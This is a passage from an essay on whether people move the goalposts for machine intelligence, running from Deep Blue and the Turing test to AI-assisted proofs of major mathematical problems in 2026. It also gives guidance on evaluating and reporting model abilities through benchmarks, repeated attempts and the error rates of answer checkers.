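3. Does it predict something that the machine cannot do? If not, no future success or failure could show whether the criterion was a good one.

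A criterion can fail on timing and still be right, because people may learn something about the task from a machine's success that they could not have known before. Judging a criterion therefore means weighing the three answers together.

### Chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

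The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and that if someone proposed a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could not discuss poetry. Hofstadter had already changed his mind. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

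Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that chess "suddenly became less important" in discussions of intelligence after Kasparov's defeat. It also reports Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition, to keep humanity special. Hofstadter had a better reason than that for changing his own mind about chess.

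Hofstadter had valued chess because he thought nobody could play it so well without being able to do many other things. His standard was breadth, and he stated it 18 years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. People roughly apply the same standard to one another when they describe a prodigy with no other talents as gifted at chess rather than as a great intellect. Judging by breadth also led to correct predictions about what Deep Blue could not do. So when people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, they were correcting a mistake about what chess requires.

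Others stopped counting chess because engines win "mindlessly", as Klowden and Tao put it, by mechanically exploring possible moves. This reason is weaker. People admire a grandmaster for calculating a dozen moves ahead, and the mechanical method doesn't predict any weakness at chess, where engines now beat everyone. The decision to stop counting chess can therefore be a correction or a moved standard, depending on the person's reason for it.

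Scientific American credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with introducing a term for this broader standard, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in the year Deep Blue won. A lot of money now depends on where people set that standard. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology in its products before anyone else until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a declaration that a panel of experts must verify.

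### Conversation

Turing's imitation game was the other famous standard, and a language model met it in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers for the experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each game, a judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to say which was the person.

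Jones and Bergen instructed some of the models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included a version of ELIZA.

| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

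Judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human far more often than the half expected from random guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. In 1950 Turing had predicted a lower rate. He thought that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Both models reached that rate even without a persona.

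Scientific American notes that this success "barely made the news". The AI effect could explain that, but there were good reasons to doubt the test long before any model passed it. Ned Block published his lookup-table argument in 1981. Weizenbaum's program had made people feel understood in the 1960s, and in this experiment judges still chose it over a real person in almost a quarter of its games.

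The results suggest that the game measures something besides intelligence. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score, though the persona only added instructions on how to seem like a particular kind of person. The human participants lost most of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Nobody concludes from this that they lacked intelligence, so judges can be wrong about machines too.

People who doubted the game on these grounds before 2025 have not moved their standard, but someone who once relied on it cannot dismiss it as easily. Gilestro reports that Floridi's 2023 paper cited models' inability to pass the Turing test as evidence against them. If failing the test was evidence that models lack intelligence, passing it must be at least weak evidence that they have it.

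The new criteria also need to be testable. "It must keep up the act for an hour with an expert" predicts failures that researchers could look for, but "it must really understand" predicts none until somebody says what a system without real understanding would get wrong. Scientific American suggests that something is still missing because "being an embodied human is complex". A model without a body can't wash dishes, but people don't consider someone less intelligent because paralysis prevents her from doing so.

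### Mathematics from March to August 2026

Mathematics seemed a harder standard than chess or small talk. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that resolving deep conjectures was still out of reach for "a completely autonomous AI", but they thought it very plausible that AI tools would soon greatly help people trying to resolve them. They warned that new technology might quickly make anything they wrote on the subject outdated.

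In May OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. In July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another, and announced the result with the words "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". A colleague had suggested the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the World Cup final.

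In August a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new result about prime numbers in the attempt. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

### Three announcements

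The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where quantities such as the speed grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer, as it had for six other "Millennium" problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, with versions in ordinary writing and in Lean.

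People played a considerable part in this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's mathematicians directing 10,000 autonomous agents, which ran on a model not available to the public. Earlier human ideas also contributed. Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), an essay on Tao's blog, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result the day before. He and Alpöge had found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In both results, an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster gave much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed this kind of construction.

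On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems, and classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly

234 / 4,000 ≈ 6%

of the problems it had tried. In March Tao had put the success rate on the Erdős problems at 1% or 2%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

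One of the October papers brought the Riemann hypothesis much closer. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which this function equals zero. Each is a complex number, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the usual estimate:

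- with the October result, by at most roughly *x*^(7/8);
- with the Riemann hypothesis, by at most roughly *x*^(1/2).

For *x* = 10^16, the first limit is about 10^14 and the second about 10^8, so the hypothesis makes the estimate about a million times more precise.

Humans seem to have contributed little to most of the October results. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The zeta function result was an exception, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more. They also note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much mathematical advice the other prompts contained.

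Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, only in Lean. He had tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

Mathematicians had settled how to judge such a proof before they saw it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean eight days earlier. The answers appeared the day after the release, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

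1. Does the formal statement match the real hypothesis? It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is every step valid? Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

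### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

In an account that Zvi quotes at length, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a large share of the work. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding real situation. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gave one example of what impressed him. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a number system built from polynomials. Stepanov's proof of that version relies on multiplicity, meaning that an expression can equal zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links.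 Alpöge expected this line to astonish his fellow mathematicians.

His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about determinants connected with Stepanov's method, to 16 November. The proof therefore drew on earlier mathematicians, Alpöge's judgement, Claude, and a result that a rival company's model had found six weeks before.

Klowden and Tao's March estimate, which was about AI working alone, held for about seven months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute it, because an expert guided the work throughout. The October results are less famous but better evidence against it, since for most of them nobody seems to have helped the model after the first prompt. They included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues considered at least three worthy of a Fields Medal.

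### Deep Blue again?

Buckmaster called September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Others thought the comparison was too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, could think of nothing in the history of mathematics remotely comparable to the autumn's revolution. Romero wrote that mathematicians were watching "a field die".

Few people had expected it to happen so fast. Williams reports that Tao recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After Navier–Stokes, expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, according to a post Zvi quotes, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

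Many mathematicians were unhappy. Some objected to how the companies had behaved, some to how little people could learn from the proofs, and some to the idea that the machines were intelligent. The AI effect concerns only the last objection, since someone could think a model brilliant and still object to the company that owns it or wish its proofs were readable.

### How the companies behaved

On 11 September, Tao posted a declaration by the 25 Fields medallists and invited others to sign it. The medallists complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work the models had used. They thought this raised serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

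De Toffoli and Duede, two philosophers, point out that the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 had already set out this standard, asking companies to follow the principles of open science and to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Guillen writes that Buckmaster made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI when he announced the Euler result, the day before the company released its Navier–Stokes proof. For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians and promised to pay for workshops on understanding the results.

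Anthropic's conduct also left questions open. Torres notes that Alpöge described the timing of his announcement as "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leadership.

This affects the evidence for a model's intelligence, though not the intelligence itself, because nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much a model did alone unless they see the prompts.

### How little people understand of the proofs

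The medallists also objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians used to judge how far their understanding had come by their progress on famous problems. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. A machine can now provide the solution without new ideas or the work of making them teachable. The signatories feared that mass-produced verdicts of "true" and "false" would "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

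The next day, Tao's blog carried an essay, *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), that made this argument more precisely by distinguishing two notions of proof. In a logical proof, every step follows, so a machine can check it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede concluded that OpenAI had provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They compared this answer to "42", the computer's answer to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

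Ten days later, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were indeed getting little out of the proof. The complaint applies even more to the Riemann hypothesis. In their second essay, De Toffoli and Duede stress that a proof lets people check a theorem for themselves, without trusting anyone. A mathematician who can't follow 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the programs that checked them.

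Understanding is an old criterion in mathematics, so it is less suspicious than it might seem that people began to emphasise it just when machines could prove theorems. The magazine's introduction to the second essay nevertheless advertises "a radical new definition" of proof. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding and not only proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute wanted a proof about Navier–Stokes "because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding". In March, Klowden and Tao had predicted that proving theorems would increasingly become separate from the reasoning that people need to discover and understand proofs.

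Mathematicians apply the criterion to one another too. De Toffoli and Duede recall that Thurston faced the opposite criticism in 1993, when two colleagues complained that he had announced a great insight without a sufficiently complete proof, which could block other people's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof but had less reason to trust it than the one Alpöge announced, which they could not understand.

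The criterion also implies that people will struggle to build on machine-made proofs. The evidence for this is mixed. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cite the result about the zeta function, and that it had already led to follow-up work. Alpöge's timeline also begins with one of OpenAI's results. But models did much of this building, and perhaps they can build on a proof that people can't understand. De Toffoli and Duede would not call such a proof a solution, because they require a solution to be something human mathematicians can understand and use.

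The conclusion that AI has not "really" solved these problems is a judgement about the proof rather than the prover, so it is not an example of the AI effect, although it resembles one. If a reclusive genius had published the same 17 million lines, the same reasoning would imply that she hadn't solved the problem either, but nobody would doubt her intelligence. The conclusion becomes an example of the AI effect only when someone infers that a model doesn't understand its proof because people don't. That does not follow, just as a pupil's failure to follow a lecture does not show that the lecturer is confused.

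### Whether the machine is intelligent

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that AI had not produced it alone and could not have. If AGI had arrived, he wrote, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the process.

Klowden and Tao had written about completely autonomous AI in March, so Marcus did not invent the demand for independence after the fact. His claim can also be tested, because it implies that current models cannot solve such a problem without an expert's guidance. The October results are already some evidence against this, though none of those problems was as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

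But independence fails as a standard for intelligence when applied to people. A doctoral student who proves a theorem under close supervision is still intelligent, and no one thinks less of Alpöge because Claude outpaced him near the end. Marcus was writing about general intelligence, for which working independently on many kinds of task may well be a fair requirement. Williams raises the similar possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. People made the same demand for breadth after Deep Blue, and it is reasonable now for the same reasons. But a great mathematician who couldn't plan a wedding would still count as intelligent, so a lack of breadth is no reason to withhold the word altogether.

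Guillen follows a group of social scientists in regarding language models primarily as a cultural technology, which lets people use knowledge that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. On this view, a new idea from a model should make mathematicians proud, because their community made it possible. He had written most of his essay in August, and it begins by imagining that a model has settled both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could accuse him of changing his standard in response to such results. But since he expected his view to survive both, it is unclear what a model could do to refute it. People also depend on accumulated knowledge, as Guillen emphasises, so this dependence cannot by itself show that a system isn't intelligent.

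Hofstadter concluded that chess never required thought, but none of these critics concludes that proving theorems never required intelligence. That stronger version of the AI effect would be harder to justify for mathematics than it was for chess. People knew what had replaced a grandmaster's thinking because engineers could explain how Deep Blue chose its moves. Nobody can yet explain how Claude came to suggest the chain of theta lifts, so we don't know whether it bypassed the kind of thinking a mathematician would have needed.

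The content of the proof may help settle this. In March, before the machine succeeded, Tao expected that a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between areas, a standard that applies equally to people. Alpöge's description suggests that the proof may meet it. He calls one of its two starting ideas "new and shocking" and says the argument brings all of number theory together. Other mathematicians will have to find those ideas in the code before anyone can say how many of them were Claude's.

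## How to test and report a claim about a model's ability

Most claims about what language models can do depend on test scores, and many of the tests were meant for people. Even a correct score on a professional exam may not mean for a model what it would mean for a person, but the public naturally assumes it does when a company announces that its model passed.

### What a test takes for granted

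In a driving test, the examiner watches the candidate park and turn at junctions, but doesn't check whether she can tell a real stop sign from a picture of one on a poster, because anyone who can pass the rest of the test can do that too. A self-driving car might pass the same test and still brake for a stop sign on a poster.

Intelligence tests rely on similar regularities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. According to Pothos and Widdows, the scores also predict academic success, job performance, health and how long people live. Psychologists found these links by studying people, so they may not hold for a model.

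In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare testing a model in this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They use a simple equation to explain when scores are comparable:

answer to a question = baseline + loading × trait + noise

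Psychologists require measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait being tested, such as reasoning ability or extraversion, have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An answer's loading is how strongly it depends on the trait. If the loadings differ between people and models, the same score can reflect different levels of the trait, or something other than the trait.

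A model can seem to have an ordinary personality on a test just by giving the same answer to every statement. Suppose half the statements are reverse-scored, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything then scores 4 on half the statements and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. That is within the range of people's averages in one large sample, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait.

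Models' scores on different tests are also correlated, even more strongly than people's. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. But abilities can improve together without one causing the other, as cameras and processors do in newer phones. Krakauer points out that later models are better at nearly everything and that companies train them on much of the same data. The factor's share fell to 64% in his most recent group of models, though that group had only four.

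A model's training data may also include the test questions. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions and how the answers were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a particular score, so we can't learn much from their results.

Even a typically human pattern of mistakes can mislead. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and responds when the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier, such as two. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance. Like people, models responded to lures more often than to comparable items that weren't lures. But they also responded far more often than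 people did to ordinary items that didn't match. Reporting only the lure result would wrongly suggest that models do the task as people do.

### An IQ of 121 or 81

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) tested models using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading classification of human abilities. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and about 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Reddy tested four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing.

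Reddy scored each answer twice, once by whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea. The models' IQs ranged from 85.0 to 121.4. Across 1,800 answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.175. On acquired knowledge, every model got 100% for exact matches but only 25–62% from the judge. Reddy concluded that human frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with language models.

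The study is too flawed to support this conclusion. It lists nine models, but one appears twice and only eight have scores. The abstract gives the exact-match accuracy on acquired knowledge as close to zero and then, in the next sentence, as 100%. Reddy's example of the paradox is a model that answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris. That answer fails the exact match but satisfies the judge, the opposite of the pattern in the results. A scoring error could explain the results more easily than an alien form of intelligence could.

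The IQs are no more reliable. Reddy calculated them with the usual formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − human average) / human standard deviation

The paper gives no source for the human figures. Four of the eight IQs are exactly 85, 100 or 115, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from real human norms. The judge gave GPT-5 higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5's IQ was 100.0 and Gemini's was 121.4. With a different statistical method, Gemini's IQ was 80.7, which would move it from the top 8% of people to the bottom 10%.

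*A Definition of AGI* (2025) applied the same theory without calculating IQs. It scored ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 got 27%. GPT-5 got 57%, with full marks for two abilities and nothing for another. These models are now old, but the example still shows why a breakdown is useful, because a system that was mediocre at everything could also get 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this approach doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

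### What benchmarks measure

Researchers can't measure reasoning directly, so they choose tasks that they think require it and draw conclusions from the scores. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores justify such conclusions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check this. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other things. If models' maths scores follow their reading scores as closely as they follow other maths scores, both kinds of test may mainly reflect how much training the models had.

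For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it;
- 32.4% compared models with people;
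- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will add very long numbers. Leading models from 2025 often got such sums wrong.

Bean and colleagues also consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths word problems, generally valid as a test of maths at that level, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning". Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some questions secret. They also recommend defining the ability precisely, reporting uncertainty and analysing the mistakes.

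Their review does not cover tests that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones that make the news. When two of the experts assessed the same paper, their judgements were only moderately consistent.

### Giving people the same test

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a fairer way to compare AI systems with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking. They recommend three steps:

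1. Test the system on a variety of private tasks for each faculty, and have an independent party check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people that the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

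The rule about tools matters because a history quiz becomes a test of searching if the model can look things up online. People should then be able to search too.

They are too generous to people when they write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. Such a system would beat half of the sample on each faculty taken separately, but it is much easier to be above the median on one faculty than on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only (1/2)^10, or about 0.1% of people, would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are related, so the true share is larger, but probably still well below half. Anyone who denies that a model has general intelligence because it is below the median on one faculty is using a standard that most people fail.

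Burnell and colleagues describe a method but do not yet have results. They say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *AwarenessBench* (2026) covers some of these abilities. On that benchmark, the best model outperformed all three groups of people on 9 of 13 cognitive functions, but models lagged in metacognition and self-awareness.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should compare models with people only under human-like constraints, such as limited memory, and should look for signs that the underlying process is similar. This is reasonable for testing whether a model thinks as people do. But the constraints are irrelevant to whether it can do a task, just as a calculator can multiply without having a person's limited memory.

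### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose a model solves a particular problem in 10% of independent attempts. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. A company could truthfully report either figure as the success rate if something can reliably pick out a correct answer. Without such a checker, the user would typically have about five right answers and 45 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart.

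Even a small error rate in a checker can make a model look more able than it is. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts will be right only 69% of the time, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69. If the model can never solve the problem, the checker will still accept at least one of 50 wrong answers about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) treats an occasional accepted answer as insufficient evidence of ability when wrong answers can pass. Running the same checker again won't help if it repeats its mistakes.

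The calculation also assumes a 10% chance on this particular problem. A model can average 10% on a collection by always solving the same 10% of the problems and never solving the others, and 50 attempts at each problem will not help it solve more of them.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 simulated business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row averaged 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its attempts. If it had that chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.5831^20 ≈ 0.002%). Its estimated chance of doing so averaged 46.89%, so it must have been very reliable on nearly half the tasks and much less reliable on the others.

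One successful attempt may be enough for someone who wants a new proof, but someone who wants invoices paid correctly needs every attempt to succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that success in repeated attempts reveals solutions the model can already produce occasionally, but doesn't predict how well it will do after more training.

Failed attempts also cost money. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the cost per success must include failures, recovery from errors and people's time spent reviewing the work. Each of the October results in mathematics from OpenAI took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If all of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company tried took that much, each of the 234 or so full solutions cost about

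4,000 × 3 / 234 ≈ 51 hours.

The success rate also depends on which problems the model tries. Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 results from 4,000 problems, about 9%, with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Neither rate measures the model's ability independently of the problems chosen.

Human help can matter as much as the number of attempts. An expert who suggests the right approach may make a hopeless problem manageable. Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* discusses First Proof, which tests AI on research mathematics and forbids human mathematical input. This rule makes the results easier to interpret, but the test doesn't measure what a mathematician and a model can do together.

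### Reasons to preserve the magic

If a model solves a problem in one of 50 attempts, people in awe of the model who hear only about the success may assume that it can solve the problem every time. People who hear about the 49 failures may dismiss the success as luck, although one right answer is enough for a user who can reliably check the answers.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from emphasising the apparent magic of AI, because it seems to attract people who know little about the technology. They warn that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. But in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, they add that these customers may overestimate what AI can do, and they call for clear messages about its limits.

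The commercial case for presenting AI as magical is not that strong, however. The researchers' own experiment with AI music gave it no clear support, and Allison Chen and colleagues' video on next-word prediction made people like language models *more*. Tully and colleagues also think professional customers may respond better to transparency and accuracy, so a company selling to hospitals could have good reason to explain how its system works.

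Awe can lead people to trust a model with work it can't do. Sühr and colleagues point to the attention models received for their bar exam results, and to three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented. Passing the exam is reasonable evidence that a person won't invent cases, but not that a model won't. The example doesn't show that awe caused the lawyers' mistake, though, because they may never have heard of the exam results.

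Playing down a model's ability also has risks. An office manager who hears that a model "only predicts words" might conclude that it can't do any damage and give it access to the company's files. But if the words are commands and the software carries them out, the model can delete those files. A programmer who hears the same phrase might decide not to look for security flaws that a model could find. These examples are hypothetical, and the video on next-word prediction did not clearly lower people's ratings of models' mental capacities.

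### How developers and journalists word their claims

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's Alexander Wei, who called this "a longstanding grand challenge in AI". Wei also said that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

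That is more detail than many claims include, but Wei's phrase "the same rules as human contestants" left important questions open. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that models often produce many solutions and choose the best, as if several students worked separately and submitted only their best answer. It also quotes the Olympiad's president as saying that the organisers could not validate how much computing the companies used or whether people had helped. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the competition's graders objects to claims that the AI solutions were "officially graded", because consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the official process.

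Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* accepts the gold-medal result but argues that it was poor evidence of progress. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

News reports of OpenAI's October 2026 results varied a good deal. Dent wrote that the company had "posted hundreds more results on major math problems", and reported OpenAI's claim that most came from a single prompt. The headline of Palazzolo's report on the same release, *How OpenAI Beat Math*, makes mathematics sound finished, although the model had fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had quoted Tao describing "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". Scientific American's Olympiad headline tended to play down the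 result, ending "But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed".

Researchers have also changed how they describe benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues note that early image benchmarks were simply called datasets or databases. In 2020, "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" introduced MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, as a measure of knowledge acquired in training. The paper introducing a later version described MMLU and similar benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", a claim the original paper had not made. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times as much weight, and nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

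These examples don't show which kind of wording is most common, but they do show that developers can provide much of the missing information. With the October results, OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, the computing used, many Lean proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

### Four separate statements

A report of what a model can do should keep four things apart:

1. **What the system did.** This includes the task, how many problems the system tried and solved, and who or what checked the answers.
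2. **How it did it.** The report should name the model and its tools, and give the number of attempts, the full cost and any human help. It should also mention whether the answers could have been in the training data.
3. **How people do under the same conditions.** The report should describe the people and their tools, or admit that nobody has made the comparison.
4. **What the writer infers about ability.** The writer should add what result would show that the inference was wrong.

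"It predicts the next word" belongs in the description of how the system did the task, and should appear in the claim about its ability only if the writer can name failures to expect from a system that works this way.

Other proposals overlap with this list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists the task, the budget, the versions and the human role among the things researchers should record. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration want researchers to disclose their use of AI.

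An inflated claim about the October results might be "AI has beaten mathematics". It could become:

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. It fully solved about 234 and solved special cases of about 100 more, and 42% of the results have complete proofs that a computer has checked. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. No group of mathematicians has worked through the same list under the same conditions for comparison. The model can do some original research in mathematics, but it did not solve most of these problems, so it would be wrong to infer that it can solve most open problems.

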